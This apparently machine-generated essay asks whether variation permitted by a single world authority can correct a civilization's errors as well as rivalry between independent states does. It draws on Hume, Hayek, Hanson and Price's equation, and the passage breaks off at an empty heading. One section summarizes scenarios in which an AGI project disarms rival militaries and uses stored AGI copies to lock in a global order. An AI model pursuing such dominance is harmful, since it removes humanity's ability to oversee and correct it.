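# Designed Diversity and Real Rivalry as Ways of Correcting a Civilization's Errors

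## What is the dispute about?

Error correction is the process by which a society discovers that one of its laws, policies or moral norms is bad and replaces it with something better. For much of history, this happened partly through competition between independent states. A country with a ruinous economic system fell behind its neighbors, lost people or territory to them, or copied them. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and economists have asked what would happen to error correction if the whole world came under a single authority. Optimists answer that the authority could let many communities live differently and copy whatever works. Critics reply that this would be a poor substitute for competition between independent powers, because an authority that permits experiments can also prop up failed ones and suppress successful ones.

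The dispute concerns designed diversity and rivalry. Designed diversity is variation among communities, regions or institutions that one authority permits or creates, and could end. Rivalry is competition between independent powers with no common superior. Either might drive selection, which here means any process in which some variants grow or spread while others shrink or end.

### A single authority

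A world under one authority is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition depends on who can overrule whom and allows any form of government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than the best humans in every field) whose plans nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another, if it coordinates behavior across the world. A treaty system strong enough to bind every country would qualify too. But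 a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and block paths of evolution that lead somewhere terrible. The main danger is that everything depends on one system. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model, but a bad singleton has no other states to do this. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by maintaining an "internal ecology of different societies", which is the hope behind designed diversity. The dispute is about whether an ecology that somebody maintains can correct errors in the way that one nobody controls does.

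### How AI could produce one, and make it last

The question has become less remote because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar describe how AGI could lead to a single world authority. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI then accelerates AI research enough, the project soon has superintelligence. With that it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then govern the world in practice, whatever its founders intended. This outcome depends on AI progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and staying inside one project.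 A private company is the least likely to get that far, since its own government could take control. Other countries could threaten a government-led project with war or withhold parts for making chips. MacAskill and Hadshar call the scenario speculative and the note closer to work in progress.

Others find the forecast implausible. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) point out that no entity in history has held uncontested military and economic dominance. They also see no clear reason why the many parties in a democratic system would agree to create one. Their objection is about how likely a singleton is, and it leaves open how well one would correct its mistakes. Anyone tempted to build a singleton would want to know that beforehand, since it might be impossible to undo.

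That permanence is called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run future drops sharply and far fewer possibilities remain. Global value lock-in is the lock-in of the values of all powerful actors. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could bring it about. The power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the means to do so, then stores copies of the AGI in many places. It periodically reloads an original copy to check that the working systems still hold to their first goals, as if the Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The power does not need all this at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and those twenty to gain forty more.

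Past regimes had no such machinery, and they also faced other societies that could defeat or influence them. Finnveden and colleagues recall that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. MacAskill concedes that a one-world government, with no foreign societies around it, would lose "one historically important source of pressure to change".

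Still, an order can be permanent in some respects and open to change in others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all but a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The hope for designed diversity depends on an order of roughly that kind.

### The hope of an open order

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) contains the best-known proposals for keeping a civilization open to improvement. It calls for a morally exploratory world and for political experimentalism, by which MacAskill means increasing cultural and intellectual diversity. One way to do this is to build charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. Cato Unbound recounts that the economist Paul Romer popularized the idea in a 2009 talk as a way to improve institutions in poorer countries. MacAskill's interest is wider. In the script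 for an explanatory video, *what is value lock in youtube video*, Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists also try charter cities, so that everyone can see whose ideas work. Free speech would help better ideas spread, and fairly free migration would let people "vote with their feet", a phrase from the book quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*.

The other large proposal, which MacAskill shares with the philosopher Toby Ord, is the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity debates what a good life and a good society are. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society that does not know its destination but is well placed to find a good one. Such a society keeps many futures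 possible and arranges its debates so that better arguments win over time. More practically, he recommends in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that major new laws and institutions lapse after, say, twenty years unless renewed. His precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose members began under interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and had them in force four years later.

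MacAskill is critical of world government because a single global culture might suppress valuable practices, and he credits military rivalry with useful inventions. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser finds this in tension with MacAskill's warning, two chapters earlier in the same book, that great-power war, a foreseeable result of military rivalry, could end in human extinction. Schliesser also observes that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval in the book is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China, a local trial that a one-party state allowed.

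The proposals nonetheless lean toward a strong central authority. MacAskill admits to a "lock-in paradox", in which a civilization has to lock in some institutions to stop something worse from locking in everything. He suggests, among other things, international limits on how populous one country may become. Goldstein and Salib show how much force a long reflection could require. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after two centuries, so people who want 200 years to think before such a change must first prevent that growth. A power able to do that is already close to a singleton, and the economist Robin Hanson objects, in the 2022 review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that it would itself risk causing lock-in.

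### Error correction in four steps

For any method to correct a society's errors, variants must arise, something must judge them, the judgment must have consequences, and the better variant must spread. If any of these steps fails, the method fails. A province may invent a better way of teaching children to read, but the country gains nothing if nobody compares the results, or if the ministry compares them and carries on as before. The founders of the Seasteading Institute, who wanted to build new societies in international waters, had all four steps in mind. As Cato Unbound describes their plan, good models of government would attract residents and poor ones would fail.

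| Step | Rivalry | Designed diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Variants arise | Any independent power can try something new. Others can stop it only by pressure or force. | The authority permits or creates the variants, and can end them. |
| Something judges them | Survival, growth, war, trade and migration. No verdict binds everyone. | An evaluator: the authority, a body it appoints, or residents choosing where to live. |
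| The judgment has consequences | Losers shrink, reform or come to an end. | The authority decides whether losers close, reform or receive a rescue. |
| The better variant spreads | Winners expand, or others copy them. No superior can forbid it. | Others copy the winner, or people move to it, unless the authority objects. |

In the table, the evaluator is whoever or whatever decides which variants count as successes. A veto is a higher authority's power to stop even a successful variant from continuing or spreading. Elimination is the end of a losing unit, such as a state, firm or community, and does not include its people moving away or its leaders changing course. Emulation is copying a more successful unit, which can happen without any unit being eliminated. The Third Reich was eliminated, whereas Japan changed course under foreign pressure by returning to firearms, and its state survived.

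The two columns describe pure types, and real cases mix them. A small country with a brilliant constitution has no superior to forbid it, but a large neighbor may still crush it. A unified state, for its part, can learn without running variants side by side. Goldstein and Salib, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argue that elections correct errors over time because citizens can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they notice when things are going badly. Since a singleton could be a democracy, this is a serious reply to the view that correction requires rivals. The argument is weakest in relying on voters to notice, which is easier when they can see how people live across a border.

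### Errors of means and errors of ends

A society makes an error of means when it fails at what it is trying to do, as when a farm reform meant to feed people causes famine. It makes an error of ends when it succeeds at something it should not be doing, such as maintaining a profitable and well-run slave economy. A method that corrects one kind of error may leave the other uncorrected or make it worse.

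Rivalry selects societies for their power to survive and grow. A state that cannot feed its army loses out, but a cruel state does so only where cruelty makes it weaker. MacAskill says that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally superior, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure to push in a desirable direction. Designed diversity can do better, because an evaluator is free to judge societies by kindness or justice. But the experiments do not test the evaluator's own ends, so a cruel authority that runs them carefully will learn to be cruel more efficiently.

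MacAskill trusts reason, reflection and empathy to correct a civilization's ends, though on the Dwarkesh Podcast he called the influence of good moral arguments on what people believe "a weak force, unfortunately". His main historical case is the abolition of slavery, much of which he traces to the campaigning of a fairly small group of Quakers. Schliesser replies that this account plays down revolution and war, and leaves the Haitian revolution mostly to the endnotes. If persuasion brought about abolition, a peaceful singleton with free speech could correct its ends the same way. But a singleton can by definition defeat every internal threat, so if revolt and war were a substantial part of the cause, it has closed off one of the ways in which people have corrected bad ends.

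Goldstein and Salib are less worried, because markets can serve people's preferences even when the participants are selfish. They grant that fixed values look more worrying to anyone who thinks welfare is something other than getting what one prefers. So part of the dispute depends on how mistaken one thinks present values are.

### The questions to be answered

The critics' case depends on whether losing states and firms actually disappear, and whether societies have improved because of those disappearances or because the survivors copied more successful rivals. It also depends on whether good ideas have survived because no one had the authority to forbid them everywhere.

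Defenders of designed diversity also have questions to answer. Can an authority commit itself to letting failures end and successes spread when it keeps the power to do otherwise? What have governments that ran such experiments done with the results? Could simulated selection replace real selection? Rivalry also does harm, through wars and through contests in which each side gives up something they all value for fear of falling behind. How great is that harm, and could one authority keep the peace while leaving the rest of the competition alone?

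## How is rivalry supposed to correct errors?

The critics' argument comes in pieces, from philosophers and economists who wrote over nearly three centuries and often had other purposes in mind. Put together at full strength, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Organizations decay. Governments, firms and legal systems grow more rigid and self-serving with age, and few renew themselves without outside help.
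2. Insiders misjudge their own failures. The people who run an organization benefit from its present form, and they hear mostly from others who benefit too.
3. Outside pressure deals with failure whether or not insiders recognize it. A failing state with strong rivals either reforms or loses people, wealth and territory until it comes to an end.
4. Nobody can forbid a success abroad. When an independent state finds a better way of doing things, its neighbors have no authority to stop it.
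5. A single authority at the top removes both pressures. It has no rival that could force it to reform or take its place, and no variant lies beyond its reach.
6. Therefore variation that one authority permits cannot replace rivalry.

The critics' conclusion does not follow from the authority's powers alone, because an authority that can rescue failures and veto successes might choose to do neither. Its provinces would then face much the same pressure as independent states. The critics have to add that an authority with these powers will sooner or later use them badly. Their argument is stronger when it concerns the authority's own mistakes, since nobody is in a position to discipline the authority, however strict it is with its provinces.

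### Hume and Kant on neighboring states

The oldest part of the argument is about learning. In *The Rise of Arts and Sciences*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1742) claimed that nothing helps learning more than a number of neighboring, independent states that trade and deal with one another. One reason is emulation, since each state tries to match the others, but Hume cared more about the "stop" that small territories put to power and authority. In a later essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, he added that emulation keeps industry alive in all the rival nations, so one nation's gain need not be another's loss.

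Hume used "power" to mean a ruler's ability to oppress. In a large state, each act of violence falls on some distant part of the country, and the majority hardly notices. A discontented province is afraid to rebel because it does not know what the others will do. In a small state, everyone hears of an injustice at once. Hume used "authority" to mean the hold of a great reputation over people's minds, which he thought just as harmful to free inquiry. Borders weaken it because nations that are jealous of one another do not take each other's opinions on trust. The French had embraced Descartes's philosophy, and other Europeans soon discovered its weak points. Foreigners likewise gave Newton's physics its most severe examination.

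Hume's mechanism needs independent judges and no one with a veto. It works without eliminating any state, as when Descartes was refuted without anyone conquering France. Hume comes closer to elimination when he suggests that interruptions in learning would be good for the sciences, if they did not also destroy so many books, because they break the hold of old masters. In his account, the Stoics, Epicureans and other ancient schools never regained their standing, and their fall made people warier of new sects.

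Hume gave two examples of what happens without borders. The medieval Catholic Church was "really one large state within itself", and as it spread, Aristotle's philosophy replaced the variety of ancient schools. China was a single empire with one language and one law, where the teaching of Confucius spread throughout without resistance and later generations did not dare to dispute it. His account is weak evidence about China, which he never visited. *‘One vast empire’*, Dodds's modern study of how the Scottish Enlightenment wrote about China, connects the belief that European science had to uncover a secretive China with British colonizing behavior in East Asia a century later.

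Immanuel Kant drew a harsher lesson from China. In his 1786 essay *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, he argued that the danger of war restrains despots, because a state needs wealth to be powerful and people without freedom do not work hard enough to produce it. China, he wrote, had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy to fear. If he was right about the mechanism, outside pressure can improve the conduct of rulers who care nothing for their subjects.

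Hume had noticed the same absence of enemies, but he thought it protected freedom rather than destroying it, as Kant believed. In a footnote he observed that China had no neighbors except the Tartars, so it had let its army decline into a poor militia that could not put down a general revolt. The emperor therefore had to govern by law. Hume thought a monarchy of this kind might be the best of all governments if it could defend itself. Neither philosopher had the evidence to show which effect was larger. But Hume's argument does little to support a singleton, because it depends on the people being able to overthrow their ruler, and nobody could overthrow a singleton.

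In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant hoped that a voluntary federation of states would end war. Yet he preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to their fusion under one overgrown power. He expected a lasting peace to rest on a balance among states in lively competition.

### Selection without foresight

Hume's foreign critics had to understand Descartes to find the faults in his philosophy, but economists later showed that competition can improve a whole population even when its members understand very little. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that the economy can select good decisions even though firms cannot know which decision will bring the most profit. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers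 leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight even though they chose it by chance.

This is the best support for the claim that rivalry corrects mistakes insiders cannot see. But Alchian acknowledged that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not meet an ideal standard, just as somebody wins a race even if every runner loafs. Rivalry among badly governed states will therefore favor the least bad of them.

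The other limit is that competitors can survive by luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs continued the game, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky rather than well run. The problem is greater for states because there are only about two hundred of them, so a few lucky survivors can easily distort the result.

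The travelers also illustrate a drawback of elimination. If the gasoline supplies move to a different road, some of the stranded travelers can set off again, but a society that no longer exists cannot recover, even if its way of life would have suited the new conditions.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to doubt that an evaluator can replace competition. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, he compared competition to exams and sporting contests, which would be pointless if everyone knew the results beforehand. He argued that competition is valuable because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, such as who can make a product most cheaply. Suppose an authority sets up ten kinds of school and ranks them by test scores. It will learn which kind raises scores, but it may never learn that parents cared more about something it did not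 measure unless it lets them choose schools and lets the unpopular ones close.

Hayek argued that in the cases where competition is most useful, nobody can check how well it worked, because the checker would already have to know the facts that competition was meant to discover. We can only ask whether societies that rely on competition have done better on the whole. He thought history showed that they had.

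The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, puts more weight on the removal of failures. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that systems learn by removing parts, which is different from the parts themselves learning. In the earlier *Antifragile* (2012), he gives the example of a city's restaurants, which are good as a group because individual restaurants are fragile and keep going out of business. If each one could last forever, Taleb thinks, the food would be no better than a cafeteria's. He adds that failures have to stay contained for this to work. A plane crash makes later flights safer, whereas the collapse of one bank makes the collapse of the next more likely. The damage from a war between great powers spreads more like that of a bank collapse than that of a plane crash.

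All these examples involve businesses, which compete under a government that can bail them out or ban their products. They are not rivals in the critics' sense because they have a common superior. So if markets correct errors well, an authority can have the power to interfere and still leave selection mostly alone, which counts against the critics' conclusion. Their best answer is that governments have rivals too. A government that protected too many bad firms would fall behind a foreign government that did not, but a singleton would have no foreign rivals.

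### Rot and drift

Hanson has made two versions of the argument about the world as a whole. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes systems that keep innovating, such as biospheres and industries with many firms, from systems that decay, such as individual organisms, firms, empires, legal codes and software. In software, each change to a large program tends to tie together parts that used to be separate, which makes the next change harder, until the owners rewrite the program from scratch. In Hanson's examples, single units decay, but a large population of units renews itself by replacing its members. He asks which kind of system a world government would resemble and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay, but he leaves both questions open.

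The argument is an analogy, and the evidence for some of its cases is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but the research Hanson cites found that they are no more likely to die than young ones. Legal codes become tangled, but the emperor Justinian simplified Rome's, which suggests that a single authority can sometimes renew its own institutions. The evidence on states is more favorable to Hanson, who later added a 2023 study in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

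A decaying world government would be more dangerous if it survived than if it collapsed and allowed a fresh start. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns that a world government could preserve itself even if it did harm, because it would face no outside threats. But he expects the first attempt to fail, because it would promise more than it could deliver and, without a foreign enemy to unite people, would inspire less loyalty than nations do. He imagines many people vowing "never again" afterward.

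More recently, Hanson has worried about cultural drift, by which he means change in a culture's norms that selection no longer keeps in check. He presented the idea in an April 2024 essay, *Beware Cultural Drift*, and in a talk at the Manifest conference that year. He argued that competition between cultures has done more to keep norms adaptive than change within any one of them. In the last few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war now put much less pressure on those that remain. Norms keep changing, but bad changes seldom bring a culture down. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a symptom. He expects several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation, during which groups such as the Amish and Mennonites, who double in number about every twenty years, could come to dominate.

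*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a reply to the talk, asks from whose point of view this is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it always has. Hanson's fears, such as a less liberal world and the loss of what modern civilization has built, are those of someone inside the losing culture. The objection is a good one, because calling a norm adaptive means only that it helps a culture last and spread.

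Cultural drift also raises a difficulty for the critics, because it is supposed to be happening now, in a world with about two hundred states and no singleton. If Hanson is right, political independence is not enough to keep selection going. Governments also have to differ from one another and suffer when they choose badly. In the post on rot, he observes that officials in many countries already hesitate to depart from a global consensus on things like medicine, finance and nuclear power.

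In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that for most of history governments were too incompetent to run much of life, so they left it to competition, which kept cultures adaptive. More capable governments could let societies manage with less competition and drift further. Such governments could also reverse the drift if people directed them toward adaptive goals. Hanson writes that he cannot think of a more promising solution to cultural drift than futarchy, a system he invented in which a society chooses a measure of success and then adopts the policies that betting markets predict will raise it. Futarchy is a surprising choice for this critic because, like designed diversity, it needs somebody to choose the measure of success.

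### Somin's case against world government

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a more political case in an essay for the Cato Institute. He supports free trade and nearly open borders, and he opposes world government for much the same reason, because people harmed by its policies would have nowhere else to go. States now compete for investors and skilled workers, which limits how badly they can treat them, and they also learn from each other's example. Like Caplan, Somin thinks that the sight of the West helped bring down communism, and that the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged others in Latin America.

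Leaving a country also has an advantage over voting in one. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little reason to study policy, and Somin expects them to know even less about the policies of a world government. Someone deciding where to live gets the result they choose, so they have a reason to learn about it. This challenges Goldstein and Salib's view that elections can correct a society's errors without rivals. Somin concedes that a world government might open internal borders, making it easier to move between regions, but he doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement inside their own countries. He also doubts that a federal constitution would protect the regions for long, because central governments tend to gain power in crises.

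One of Somin's examples depends on what counts as an error. About 140 governments have endorsed a plan for a minimum tax of 15 percent on multinational firms, but many may never pass the laws it requires. A world government could impose the tax. Somin regards this as a loss of healthy tax competition, while supporters of the plan would call that competition a race to the bottom.

Somin's greatest fear is global totalitarianism, though he puts the chance of it within a century or two of a world government's founding at far less than half. Ordinary dictatorship is more likely. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and calculates a 37 percent risk over a century, but that is actually the chance that democracy survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The risk on his assumption is about 63 percent, which makes his argument stronger than he realized.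 In a world of rival states, each democracy can be just as likely to fail, but they are unlikely to all fail at once.

Somin thinks that a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, as they did in protecting the ozone layer. The technology writer Ramez Naam applies a similar argument to AI. He would rather give almost everyone access to powerful AI than depend on a single superintelligent system, however trustworthy its builders. He writes that too much power in too few hands caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. That is true, but several of those catastrophes were also wars between rival powers.

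### The arithmetic of selection

An equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes it easier to see what these arguments assume. It divides the change in a population's average trait into the part due to selection and the part due to change within the units:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

z is a society's score on some trait, such as honesty in government, and z̄ is the average score. The growth factor w is a society's size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and trait, which is positive when societies with higher scores tend to grow faster. Δz is the change in a society's score during the period. E is the average over all societies, so the last term is the average change within societies, with faster-growing societies counting for more.

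Suppose four societies of equal size have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5, and growth factors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1. Multiplying each society's distance from the average growth factor by its distance from the average score gives 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3. The average of these products, 0.175, is the covariance. The average score therefore rises by 0.175, to 2.675, even though no society's own score has changed. If each society's score also falls by 0.1, the net gain is 0.075.

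If growth factors differ much less, at 0.98, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.02, selection adds only 0.0175. With the same drift, the average falls by 0.0825.

| | Strong selection | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factors | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.98, 0.99, 1.01, 1.02 |
| Effect of selection | +0.175 | +0.0175 |
| Net change if each society drifts by −0.1 | +0.075 | −0.0825 |
| Net change if each society learns, by +0.1 | +0.275 | +0.1175 |

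The column with weak selection and downward drift represents Hanson's view of the modern world, in which drift is no larger than before but selection has become too weak to offset it. He has some reason to expect downward drift, since a random change to a norm that works well is more likely to damage it than to improve it. A single global culture makes the problem worse because everyone in it drifts the same way, whereas when many separate societies drift at random, some of their errors cancel out.

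Internal change can also be positive, as the last row shows. Societies that learn under weak selection gain 0.1175, more than drifting societies gain under strong selection. Learning includes emulation, so the best hope for designed diversity is that a world in which societies readily copy one another's successes could improve with hardly any selection.

Selection also does not require elimination. All four societies in the example survive, and the average rises because some grow while others shrink. Elimination is the extreme case, in which a growth factor falls to zero. If the lowest-scoring society disappeared and the other three grew equally to fill its place, the average would rise from 2.5 to 3, but only three variants would be left for the next round.

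A singleton is the only unit, so there is no covariance across units and all its change is internal. The same equation also applies to the provinces inside it, whose growth factors depend partly on what the authority does. Rescuing a failing province moves its growth factor up from 0.8 toward 1, and vetoing a successful one moves its factor down from 1.2. Doing both often enough makes strong selection among the provinces weak, but if the authority does neither, that selection can be as strong as any among independent states.

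The equation holds for any trait, good or bad. If z measures cruelty and cruel societies grow faster, selection makes the world crueler. Because the equation is true by definition, it cannot show that the critics are right. They need evidence about how fast organizations decay, how badly insiders judge them, and how often outside pressure reforms or removes the failures. Independent states by definition have no superior to forbid their successes, but only historical evidence can show whether those successes needed that protection. Evidence is also needed to tell whether elections, courts or competing provinces could replace rivals in correcting errors inside a singleton, which by definition has no rivals.

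## Do losers really disappear, and does correction depend on it?

The critics' argument relies on failing societies ending, or at least on their rulers fearing that they will. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* that half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist. Since 1945, however, very few states have disappeared. If elimination is what corrects errors, there has been little correction for eighty years, even though there have been many independent states.

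### How often states end

In a later essay, *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal defines state death as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. A state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. States can also die by agreement, as Bavaria did when it joined the German Empire in 1871. If there were about 65 states at a time, each had roughly a 0.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, or 40 percent over a century.

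A death rate that high could improve the world's governments only if the badly governed states were the ones that died. Fazal concludes that survival has depended largely on geography and on changing norms about conquest. Poland, one of the book's cases, had a constitution that let a single member of parliament block any law, and this weakness helped its neighbors take its land. Under pressure from these rivals, Poland adopted a new constitution in 1791 that abolished the rule. Russia invaded the following year in response, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of the country.

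A state and its institutions also don't always end together. Russia remained a state through the revolution of 1917, which destroyed most of its institutions, while a conquered country may keep its laws, schools and religion under a new ruler. So a count of state deaths is a poor measure of how many bad institutions ended.

Conquest has changed since 1945 mainly in scale. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an introduction to that political scientist's book *Taking Territory*, explains that states still seize land, but they now tend to take small regions and then try to avoid a war. A government that loses a border district suffers for its weakness but usually carries on as before. Larger conquests may return. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, warns that the norm against conquest is crumbling, and cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

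For earlier periods, researchers have counted endings of a broader kind. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Hanson cites, used survival analysis to study how a premodern state's risk of ending changed with its age. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after founding and then leveled off. The main database contained 324 states, and *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that a second one, with 291 polities, gave a similar result. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age had no effect, so an empire was as likely to end at 20 years old as at 200.

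The larger study is the best evidence for the critics' premise that organizations decay. The leveling-off also fits this premise. If the frailest states end first, the ones that reach 200 years are unusually sturdy, and the average risk can stay flat while each survivor weakens. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often only triggers, and that whether they bring a state down depends on what is going on inside it. An invasion could be the same kind of trigger.

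The study does not show how often rivals eliminated the decayed states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how the study's main database was built and what it counts as the end of a state. Some of the states in it collapsed completely. Others changed their political form, as Rome did when the republic became an empire, or only acquired a new ruling elite, as when a warlord or a coup replaced a Chinese dynasty. A new dynasty took over much the same empire, with the same language and many of the same officials. That is closer to a change of government than to elimination, and it can happen in a country that has no rivals.

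In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of the premodern Old World, about 30 percent of states collapsed from within after their elites outgrew the positions available to them, and growing neighbors annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, since few rivals were strong enough to invade them, and they did not last proportionally longer than smaller states. The programmer built internal collapse into the model, so the simulation cannot prove that a real empire without rivals would fall. Hanson warns that a singleton might instead go on doing harm without falling.

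### East Germany and North Korea

After the Second World War, Germany and Korea each split into a communist state and a capitalist one with a shared language and history. In both cases the capitalist state became far richer. East Germany ended on October 3, 1990, when it joined West Germany. North Korea has failed much more badly than East Germany did by almost any measure, and a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of its people, but it still exists almost eighty years after its founding.

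The two states differed in what their people could do about the failure. About three million East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and West Germany treated them as citizens. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, East Germans began leaving again. Crowds protested at home, the Soviet Union declined to send in troops, and in March 1990 East Germans voted for parties that promised quick unification. North Koreans have had none of these opportunities. Mines and soldiers block the way south, the government punishes people who try to leave through China, and most citizens can learn little about life abroad.

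North Korea also had outside help. China has supplied it with food and fuel, partly because China does not want an American ally on its border. Nuclear weapons now protect the regime from invasion. A powerful ally can thus rescue a failing state in a world of rivals, just as the critics say a single authority can rescue its own failures. Failure also gives rulers a reason to change only if it harms them, and the Kim family has arranged for other people to bear the harm. The critics' third premise, that a failing state with strong rivals must reform or shrink until it ends, is therefore too strong.

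Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. A comparison within Eastern Europe helps answer whether correction requires a state to end. Poland and Hungary gave up communist rule at about the same time as East Germany, and both survived as states. East Germany disappeared because it had another German state to join. The example of the West, which Caplan and Somin both emphasize, seems to have mattered much more for the reforms in all three countries than whether the state survived.

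### How cultures replace one another

Cultures can also end without anybody dying. *Model 11*, a tutorial on simulating competition between groups, points out that the members of a defeated group can disband and join the winners, so that the group and its customs disappear.

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated how fast elimination of this kind can spread a good custom. They used ethnographers' reports of many small groups in New Guinea that fought one another, some of which broke up after losing. From the rate at which groups ended, they calculated that a single beneficial custom would need something like 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a population of groups.

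A useful custom spreads slowly when it spreads only because groups without it break up. Suppose that one group in a hundred has a custom that protects it completely from breaking up. In each generation, 10 percent of the groups without the custom break up, and the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it grows by a factor of about 1.11 (1/0.9) per generation. For half of all groups to have the custom, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes 44 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.11 ≈ 44), or 1,100 years at 25 years per generation. Few customs protect a group so well, so most would take longer. The environment may change several times in that period.

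Copying can be much faster. Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002) presents a mathematical model in which people imitate others who are doing well, including people in neighboring groups. Collins's *Boyd and Richerson's group selection* explains one of their examples, norms about drinking. Drinking does harm in the long run, but some people drink because they care much more about the present.

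Suppose almost everyone in one village disapproves of heavy drinking, so a drinker loses friends and the norm holds. In a neighboring village, almost everyone drinks, and an abstainer is left out of village life. Each custom is stable once it is common, so the second village could go on drinking for centuries even if all its members would be better off sober. But some of them know people in the first village, see that they are healthier and richer, and start to imitate them. Once enough of them do, disapproval of drinking becomes the majority view and sustains itself. A third village can then copy the second.

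Groups can copy a custom without waiting for a village to break up. If the ratio in the earlier calculation grew by 11 percent a year instead of 11 percent a generation, the custom would reach half the groups in 44 years. Boyd and Richerson also mention that copying lets a group combine good norms from several places. It can take one neighbor's schools and another's courts, whereas a conqueror usually brings a whole way of life, good and bad together.

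Collins asks whether this is selection between groups, since each person copies for their own benefit. The label matters little for the dispute about singletons, because the better norm spreads either way. The more serious limit is that imitators have to identify what made their neighbor successful. A poor country may copy a rich one's parliament building and constitution without acquiring whatever made the rich country's officials honest. Elimination does not require anyone to know why a group failed, as in Alchian's story of the travelers on randomly chosen roads. It removes all of the failing group's norms and institutions, including those nobody suspected of causing the failure.

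The model also works only if some neighbors live differently. If all the villages drink, even people who are good at copying have no sober village to copy. Hanson's worry about cultural drift is partly that this variety is being lost. Designed diversity could in principle restore it.

### Shops and concrete plants

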